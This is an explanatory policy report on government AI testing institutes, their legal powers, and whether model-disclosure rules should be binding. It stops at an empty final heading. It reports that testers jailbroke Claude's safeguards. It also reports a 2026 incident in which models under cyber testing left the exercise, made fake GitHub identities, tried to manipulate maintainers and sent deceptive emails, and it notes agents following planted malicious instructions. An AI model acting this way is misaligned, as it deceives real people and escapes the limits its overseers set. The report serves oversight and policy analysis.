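# Should government AI evaluation bodies set binding or voluntary disclosure standards?

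## What these bodies are and what is being decided

Government AI evaluation bodies are public institutes that mainly test advanced AI models and develop better ways of testing them. The United Kingdom launched the first in November 2023, and a dozen or more governments have followed. Most of the institutes cannot compel companies to do anything, so developers give them models voluntarily. The dispute is over whether the law should require developers to test their most capable models and disclose what they find, and whether the institutes should write the rules for doing so.

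The models in question are *frontier models*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines these as highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That threshold rises as more capable models are released, so lawmakers often use the amount of computing power that went into training instead.

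In an *evaluation*, testers give a model tasks under stated conditions, score its answers, and use the score to infer a risk. The conditions can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem on 30 per cent of its attempts. It will usually fail on a single attempt, but if it gets ten independent attempts and one success is enough, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Testers can also change the prompt, the tools, the time a model spends reasoning and whether its safeguards are on. Adjusting these conditions until the model shows what it can do is called *elicitation*. Without it, testers risk badly misjudging a model's abilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

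The inference from test results to abilities is the weakest part. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the test measured, which may only be accuracy at answering maths problems. The gap is wider for weapons. A model that answers exam questions about pathogens may not help someone trying to grow one. An *uplift study* costs far more than a quiz but tests this more directly, because it compares how well people do a task with the model and with, say, an internet search.

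Governments have two reasons to test AI models themselves. The first, given by the countries at Bletchley, is that nobody fully understood what these models could do, so their abilities were hard to predict. Those countries worried most about dangers in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The second reason is that the developer holds the model and the test results, so a ministry without its own testers has to take the company's word. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants policymakers to be able to answer questions such as whether a model would meaningfully help someone develop bioweapons.

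### From safety to security

The institutes date back to the summit the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, took part, as did the European Union. On the second day, several governments and the leading developers agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The UK presented its AI Safety Institute as the world's first, and the United States announced its own the same week.

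All of this depended on consent, but the UK government noted in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that several participants expected the companies' voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Others went further and suggested that in some circumstances a developer should have to prove a model safe before deploying it.

Other countries set up their own institutes over the following year. In November 2024 the US government convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

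The UK and US bodies then dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce announcement, he complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security, then said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory, since the same statement promised to hold AI systems to national security standards. The network also dropped "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

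In 2026 the US centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. For simplicity, this report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for all three stages of the centre's history. The office is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

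It is debatable how much of the shift went beyond a new name, but some of the work clearly carried over, and AI help with weapons of mass harm has been on the agenda under every name. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with the centre. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

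### What a disclosure standard can cover

A *disclosure standard* states in writing what a developer should report about a model's tests, risks, safeguards and incidents, in what form, and to whom. It differs from a safety standard, which would limit how dangerous a model may be. A developer could fully meet a disclosure standard while reporting that its model is hazardous.

| Subject | What a developer might report after testing a model for biological risk |
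|---|---|
| Tests | The threat each test stands for, the number and type of questions, the method of grading |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the prompts, tools and attempts allowed, the safeguards active during the test |
| Results | Average and best scores, the uncertainty around them, how human experts did on the same tasks |
| Safeguards | What would stop a user from getting the same help after release, and how hard testers tried to get round it |
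| Internal use | How long the company has been running the model itself, and with what access to its systems |
| Incidents | Occasions when the model acted outside its instructions, and near-misses |

The most detailed proposal for the first three rows came from outside government. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some items are routine record-keeping. Others are valuable because they are awkward for a company to answer, such as what score would have counted as evidence of danger, how much time staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. The checklist grades the reporting but not the quality of the test, so a clear account of a poor test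 can still score well.

Internal use and incidents need separate treatment because a report that accompanies a release comes too late for them. A company may run a model on its own systems well before it sells access to anyone. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) addressed that period in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, and a near-miss as an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Both can happen during training or testing, with no outsider affected or aware.

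Who should receive all this depends partly on how dangerous the details are. A full account of how testers coaxed weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to misuse it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave the sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. There are therefore at least three possible readers. The public gets the least detail but has the most freedom to criticise. A government body can receive secrets in confidence, though this may mean sharing them with many agencies. NIST reports that the US taskforce on AI testing for national security, which draws on the defence, energy and homeland security departments among others, had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. An auditor can examine the underlying records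 and publish only a verdict, whose value depends on the auditor's independence.

### Four degrees of obligation

"Voluntary" and "binding" are the two ends of a scale, and much of current practice lies between them. One case shows the differences.

A developer is eight weeks from releasing a new model. Its biologists run an uplift study in which people without specialist training work on problems that someone making a biological weapon would have to solve. Half use the model with its safeguards off, and half use internet search. The group with the model does far better, so the company knows that the model gives novices real help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weaker findings from 2025, when several companies added safeguards before release because their tests *could not rule out* meaningful help to novices.

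Suppose first that there is only guidance. NIST has circulated draft guidelines on managing the misuse of models since July 2024, and in November 2026 it issued a draft on this kind of study, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. A conscientious developer would use these documents and might call the government the same day, but a less conscientious one could tell nobody without breaking any rule. The October practices include notifying government, but they would not clearly cover this case even if a company followed them fully, because they deal with agents that act without instruction and this model did what the testers asked. The public would learn of the finding on release day if the company chose to include it in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

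CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, and Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* names three companies that have signed. If an agreement provides for pre-deployment testing, meaning tests by an outside body before release, the institute may have the model weeks ahead and find a problem even if the developer doesn't mention it. Other agencies can then learn of the problem in confidence, but the public may not. CAISI and UK AISI used to publish accounts of joint tests, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, although it was still issuing guidance. A voluntary agreement also doesn't by itself give the institute a veto, so the developer can hear its concerns and still release the model on schedule.

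The next degree is a public promise that the law may hold a company to. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If the developer's framework promises to publish the results of its biology tests with every release, and its system card then falsely reports no significant risk, the developer could face legal action. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and securities law penalises statements that materially mislead investors. But readers see the false card on release day, and the truth comes out later, through a leak, a whistleblower or a lawsuit, perhaps after someone has misused the model. The company also drafted the promise. If it had written that it "may share relevant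 findings where appropriate", a court would have little to enforce, so this route exposes the companies that promise most to the greatest legal risk.

Under a statute with penalties, the company no longer writes its own disclosure rules. The EU and California have enacted such laws, though their requirements differ. Such a law could require a full report to a regulator before release and a public summary, without hazardous details, on the day of release. The regulator would then learn of the finding while there was still time to act, the public would learn of it in outline, and an omission would be an offence even if the developer had never promised to disclose anything.

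Even then, much depends on the wording. If release triggers the duty, the company may never have to report on a model it keeps for its own use. If the law requires developers to disclose test results but not to run tests, the developer could have complied by never running the uplift study, so a badly drafted duty may reward developers for not testing. Disclosure also leaves the release decision with the developer. To stop the release, the regulator would need a further power, such as one to require proof of safety, which a few participants suggested at Bletchley.

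### Whether, who writes, who enforces

People who argue about "binding standards" are often answering different questions. One is whether disclosure should be compulsory. Another is who should write the standard, whether that is an evaluation institute, a regulator, a legislature, an industry body or independent researchers. A third is who should check compliance and punish breaches.

Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. McCaslin and colleagues had no power to impose the standard they wrote, but a legislature could adopt it. An agency that sues a company for breaking the company's own safety framework is enforcing a document that no public body wrote. The Associated Press story contrasts AI with American car safety, where a single agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, crashes cars, publishes the data and prescribes national standards.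 Someone could admire that arrangement and still think it wrong for an AI institute that depends on companies' goodwill for early access to their models. Someone else could want disclosure to be compulsory but want the institutes to have no part in enforcing it.

People who ask whether evaluation bodies should set binding or voluntary standards usually assume that these bodies should be the ones to set them. Most of the institutes began as laboratories, with researchers and borrowed access to models, and their founders gave them few of a regulator's powers.

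## Mandates and legal powers of the main institutes

Only one of the eleven bodies below, the one inside a regulator, can require a developer to hand over a model. The others work with what companies agree to lend them or with models that anyone can download.

| Body | Where it sits | What it rests on | Main work | Its own power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, under a reorganisation announced in July 2026 | Ministers' decision | Testing models, research on risks and safeguards | None |
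| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Commerce Secretary's decision | Unclassified testing, guidelines, contact with industry | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision and the EU AI Act | Supervising general-purpose models | Can demand documents and access to models |
| Japan's institute | A government IT agency | Government decision | Guidance on evaluation | None |
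| South Korea's institute | A state-funded research laboratory | AI Basic Act | Research and evaluation | None; the science minister has some |
| Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Research on testing | None |
| Canada's institute | The innovation ministry | Government decision | Commissioning research | None |
| Australia's institute | The industry ministry | Government decision | Testing, advice to regulators | None |
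| India's institute | Universities and other partners around a government hub | Government decision | Research suited to Indian conditions | None |
| France's institute | Steered by a prime ministerial secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision, no new legal entity | Coordinating existing state laboratories | None |
| China's association | A group of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Agreement among its members | Research and foreign dialogue | None |

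An institute's power to publish depends mostly on how it got the model. A developer that lends it an unreleased model can set conditions on what the institute may say. The institute needs nobody's permission for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download. For example, NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A government tester may therefore be freer to discuss a foreign rival's model in public than to discuss the strongest domestic one.

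### The United Kingdom

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 with £100 million under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November it became a permanent institute in the science and technology ministry. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers justified it by arguing that developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and that only governments could run tests that drew on very sensitive national security knowledge. They said the institute was not a regulator, and they wanted it to gather evidence so that the government would understand the technology well enough to regulate it sensibly later.

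Three years on, the AI Security Institute still describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments. Its change of name brought new partners but no new powers. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament named the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community among those partners, and announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, criticised the defence partnership as a sign that ministers were turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which the group considers a security risk in themselves. The partnerships may also limit disclosure, since an institute that works closely with defence and intelligence agencies will probably have more results that it cannot publish.

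Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the science ministry the same month. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute and responsibility for AI strategy move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Burnham could do this without an Act of Parliament because no Act had created the institute. A prime minister with less interest in AI could shrink or close it the same way.

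For now the institute has money and political attention. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October 2026 speech that it had over a hundred technical experts, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million. In late November the institute wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It added that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But the institute could not have ordered any company to act on its findings.

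#### The bill that has not come

The UK government has promised to change this. Labour's 2024 election manifesto committed the party to binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea in vaguer terms. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a law, says in a briefing that the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a 2025 plan for AI and economic growth, also promised to make the institute a statutory body.

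A statute could protect the institute's budget and independence without giving it the power to demand a model from anyone. ControlAI wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator that enforces safety standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, also wants a regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that it objects partly because the government institute's technical work is disconnected from regulatory action. If the testers find something alarming and the developer disagrees, no public body is responsible for deciding what happens next.

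The country still had no law on frontier AI by November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, praised the institute's work and then listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Several concern missing legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports, and restrict or halt deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It also thought that ministers, who answer to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable, which would leave the institute to advise on the limits.

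The MPs acknowledged that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and lie outside British jurisdiction. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used much the same fact as a reason not to legislate. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent tests because Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone.

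That makes the 2024 promise look doubtful, although ministers have not ruled out legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," said Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers are considering whether the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near-misses. This is the most concrete possibility, but the bill aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so any duty might fall on the organisations that run those services rather than on the companies that build the models.

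#### Access that others can withdraw

The institute also depends on a foreign government. During 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. The administration then reversed that request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story carried in The Straits Times. The next day the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

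In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) think that the British institute's operating model, which is built on early access, has been under threat. They rate the institute highly but worry about how much it relies on companies' goodwill.

A British statute would solve only part of the problem. It could bind a company that wants to sell in Britain, but if that company's own government told it to keep an unreleased model in the country, the company would have to defy one of the two governments or stay out of the British market. Reynolds's worry is therefore reasonable, but it applies less to a duty to publish information than to a duty to hand over the model, because a company can send a safety report to London without letting the model's weights leave the United States.

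The institute is gaining a role in standards without any new law. Narayan said in October that it would help shape a collective understanding of technical standards, and that ministers would publish an initial list of areas where they wanted progress. HM Treasury also listed the development of technical standards among the uses of the new money in its announcement. These standards would have no legal force of their own, but a later Act, a government contract or a foreign regulator could make them binding by referring to them. The institute would then have helped write binding rules that it has no power to enforce.

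### The United States

CAISI's parent, NIST, is a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it does not license products, inspect companies or fine them. For decades it has brought industry and researchers together to agree on methods, then published them for anyone to use. Its documents become binding when someone with authority adopts them. In cryptography, for example, NIST writes the federal standards, the Commerce Secretary approves them, and federal law requires government agencies to comply. Private companies have no such duty, but they usually have to meet the standards to sell encryption products to those agencies. A NIST document on what to report about an AI model could gain force in the same way, through federal purchasing, without CAISI becoming a regulator.

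CAISI has a weak legal basis. The Commerce Department created it in 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and kept it after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not put it into law, although a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could therefore rename the centre and change its aims by announcement.

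The centre's stated role changed less than its renaming might suggest, at least between 2025 and 2026. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. The current page has the same sentence, with "AI" replaced by "SI", for super intelligence. The American centre is thus mainly a contact point for companies dealing with the government, while the British institute describes its job as informing governments.

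The rest of the current list from NIST covers a good deal of ground:

- The centre develops guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry to write voluntary standards.
- It makes voluntary agreements with developers and with private evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.
- It compares American systems with those of adversaries, follows the spread of foreign AI, and looks for security holes and hidden backdoors in adversaries' models.
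- It works on evaluation methods with other departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- It represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The word "unclassified" limits what CAISI can lead by itself. Some of the most worrying questions, such as whether a model contains information about nuclear weapons that it shouldn't, need testers with access to classified information. The Energy Department and the intelligence agencies have such testers, so CAISI has to coordinate with them. A developer that wants the US government's assessment of its model may therefore have to deal with several offices, of which CAISI is only the most visible.

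The last task on the list, resisting foreign rules that CAISI considers burdensome, fits awkwardly with the others. If a European regulator asks an American company for fuller test results, CAISI may be the American body best able to judge whether the request makes technical sense. But even if its view is right, it might carry less weight with the regulator because of that instruction. The same item gives NIST staff and the centre the goal of American "dominance" in international standards, which is hard to reconcile with asking other countries to treat those standards as neutral science. CAISI is therefore a party to the dispute over binding rules as well as a source of evidence about them, though this does not make its measurements wrong.

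Nothing on the list requires the centre to publish its findings either. Ministers in London have no such duty, but the difference in resources makes a failure to publish more harmful in Washington's case. CAISI's small budget has to cover all five kinds of work. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed its continued emphasis on voluntary testing and urged the administration to secure the resources for it. CIO Dive noted in the same story that proposed budget cuts and key staff departures had raised doubts about NIST's capacity. A voluntary system needs as much money as a compulsory one, because a company has little reason to lend its best model to a tester that lacks the staff to examine it.

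### The European Union's exception

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, a few months before the EU AI Act became law. The Act gave the Commission regulatory powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models with access that may extend to source code, order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine them.

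The powers formally belong to the Commission, and the office exercises them. The office develops methods and benchmarks for judging what a model can do, as a laboratory would, but its testing supports enforcement cases. An official who suspects that a developer has understated a risk can ask for the evidence, and the Commission can punish a refusal itself. If a company refuses a request from the British or American institute, the institute can only ask again or tell other officials about the refusal.

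The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the office could use its legal power to test without employing many testers itself. The British state has its own specialists but lacks that legal power.

### How the other institutes differ

In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a study of the British, American and Japanese institutes, which it called the first wave. It found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, that all three put evaluation at the centre of their work, and that none had regulatory powers. They also did research, worked on standards and cooperated with one another.

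The description is largely accurate as history but dated as an account of the present, though the institutes' lack of regulatory powers is the part that has dated least. The British institute has moved to the centre of government and taken on more security work. The American institute is now tasked with competing with foreign rivals as well as cooperating with foreign partners. Newer institutes are often organised very differently from a laboratory within a ministry.

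Canada's and Australia's institutes most closely resemble the original British one. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 within the innovation ministry, with C$50 million over five years. (Its English abbreviation is also CAISI.) Much of the research happens at the National Research Council and through CIFAR, which funds academics. Australia announced an institute in its industry ministry a year later, with A$29.9 million. Its job is to test and monitor advanced systems and to advise the regulators that already enforce consumer, privacy and other laws. It has no legal powers itself, but it can pass concerns to regulators that do.

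Japan's AI institute, founded in February 2024, is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity and professional skills. Several ministries have input into the institute's work. Like CAISI, it belongs to an agency that normally issues guidance. It began by publishing guides to evaluation and to *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japan's 2025 AI law takes a similar approach, letting the government investigate and advise but setting no penalties for companies that ignore the advice.

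South Korea shows that a statutory institute need not be a powerful one. Its institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute by law, while the British and American bodies have no such statutory basis. But the Act gives the power to demand information from companies to the science minister, and the institute's role is to supply expertise. If Britain kept its promise to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, it could well end up with a similar arrangement.

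Singapore went further from the ministry model. In May 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. The centre already had S$50 million from a programme that began in 2022, and it works with the government's media and technology regulator, which keeps its own powers. Academics may find it easier than civil servants to publish and work with foreign colleagues, but they are in a worse position to receive company secrets or read classified intelligence.

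India and France built networks instead of a single organisation. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub in the government's AI programme, linked to universities and other partners, partly because it wanted research suited to Indian languages and social conditions. France followed within days and deliberately avoided creating a new legal entity. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise jointly steer the French institute. Four existing bodies do the work, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. A network is cheap and quick to set up, but it is less clear who in it would sign a disclosure standard, or answer for the standard if it proved bad.

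China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is looser still. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and draws on Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several government-linked institutes. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact. China's compulsory rules come from other bodies, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch.

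## Tests, guidance and assessments produced so far

In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily. They later described the test from beginning to end in a technical report of more than 40 pages.

### One test, step by step

The test relied on separate agreements that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results and did not include some frontier developers, according to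 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The British and American institutes also signed an agreement in April 2024 that allowed them to test models jointly.

The developer then decides what to share with testers. At a minimum, they get the ordinary interface, which refuses the same requests it would refuse from a customer. A version without safeguards is more useful for measuring what the model can do, because refusals can hide its capabilities. The developer can also share information about its training data, deployment plans and own test results, which helps testers find blind spots. Sharing these things carries risks for the developer, since a thief could do more harm with an unguarded model and a competitor could learn from the training details.

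Critics suspected early on that the institutes were getting only minimal access to models. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that UK AISI had had very shallow access to the first version of that model, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This inference rests only on what Anthropic didn't say, but the worry behind it is reasonable, since testers may miss a dangerous ability that users, with much more time and newer techniques, eventually find. The post contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

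How long testers have access to a model matters as much as how deep that access is. Some outside testers get no access before release, some get less than a week and some get more than 20 working days. The two institutes described their access in 2024 only as lasting a "limited period". If a model can complete a long task on one attempt in ten, testers with time for three attempts will miss that ability 73 per cent of the time, and testers with time for ten will miss it 35 per cent of the time.

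US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They then corrected the prompts and software, ran the full set of tasks, and wrote up what they found. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task and a list of tools. The model then proposed a command, and the software ran it in a sealed virtual environment and returned the output, repeating this until the model finished or ran out of steps.

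The institutes covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards, and each ran its own tests. Most of the cyber tasks were *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters. UK AISI's experts graded these by the skill a person would need, using levels such as "apprentice", which means one to three years of professional experience. When the model failed, the testers sometimes gave it hints to see how much human help it needed.

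| Tester | Tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 29 cyber challenges for a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
| UK AISI | 14 cyber challenges for an apprentice | 36% | 29% |
| CAISI | 40 cyber challenges from public competitions | 32.5% | 35% |
| CAISI | Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| UK AISI | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
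| UK AISI | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because each institute found a difference of only one task. The new model solved five tasks on the apprentice challenges, while the best comparison model solved four. On the American challenges, the new model solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14.

CAISI tested the model's knowledge of biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Given software for analysing sequences, the model did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and proteins, but it fell well short of them on laboratory protocols and on reading scientific figures. UK AISI also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings. Both institutes got past the model's safeguards with *jailbreaks*, inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse, and UK AISI could do so routinely.

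Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October. Its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reported that the two institutes had tested it, but customers choosing a model had to wait four weeks for the results. US AISI and UK AISI published them on 19 November in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. They had spent far less on running the model than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so a determined user might get more out of it.

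### Harder tasks, riskier tests

In 2024, every model failed the three British challenges that required practitioner-level skill or higher. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model, which Anthropic had announced that April, succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. The institute had also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

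A few weeks later the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It passed 71.4 per cent of expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI had earlier reported 73 per cent for Mythos Preview, presumably because the tasks or the settings were different. Anyone who compared that earlier figure with GPT-5.5's 71.4 per cent would have ranked Mythos Preview higher, which shows why people who write disclosure standards care about test conditions.

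GPT-5.5 also completed the corporate attack in two of ten attempts, but failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated company's network had no active defences, so the result is little evidence of whether the model could attack a company whose security staff are watching.

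By July 2026 UK AISI was testing a successor, Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went outside the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counts 19 actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails.

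UK AISI published an incident report on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation. This is a good example of voluntary disclosure because the institute reported its own failure. Companies that lend a government an unguarded model trust the testers to contain it, and the institute's failure to do so gives them a new reason for caution.

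### Reports, software and guidance

Results from single tests go out of date quickly, so UK AISI also combines them. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, called it the most robust public evidence from any government body on how fast frontier AI was advancing. That may well be right, but the report also went out of date quickly. The government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour; the GitHub incident came seven months later.

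The institute's most reusable product is probably Inspect, testing software it released as open source in April 2024. Anyone can use it to write a test, run a model through it and grade the answers. UK AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, tools for sealing off an agent's environment, and a way to search the long transcripts that agents produce. Shared software makes a disclosure standard easier to follow because a developer can hand over the test with the score, and someone else can rerun it.

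CAISI and UK AISI have also tested Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, jointly with UK AISI, one of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. CAISI has an interest in that conclusion because it is instructed to promote American technology, but UK AISI also found a gap in a study of its own. In that study, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

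The gap between closed and open models has shrunk to about half a year. If it stays that size, a cyber ability that testers find in a closed model today will be available in about six months in a free, downloadable model whose safeguards users can remove. A report published months after the closed model's release would leave defenders little time to use the warning.

The institutes have also written guidance. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse set seven objectives for developers. The first is to anticipate how people might misuse a model, and the last is to be suitably open about the risk. A NIST draft from January 2026 covers automated benchmarks, from choosing a test to reporting its results. UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in 2025, and in October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. Developers don't have to follow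 any of this guidance, and much of it is more about how to test well than what to tell the public. Still, legislators could use it as a starting point for a disclosure rule.

#### The international network

The network of institutes has produced less, but it has studied whether two governments testing the same model would get the same result, a question no single institute can answer alone. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model they could use without negotiating access. An exercise in July 2025 tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

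The network's new name, in use since around the end of 2025, describes this work fairly well. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how many attempts a model should get at a task. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to add to their list of best practices and unsolved problems. If the list becomes a common standard, a developer could report one set of results to several countries, though the network can't require anyone to do so.

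### When access stops

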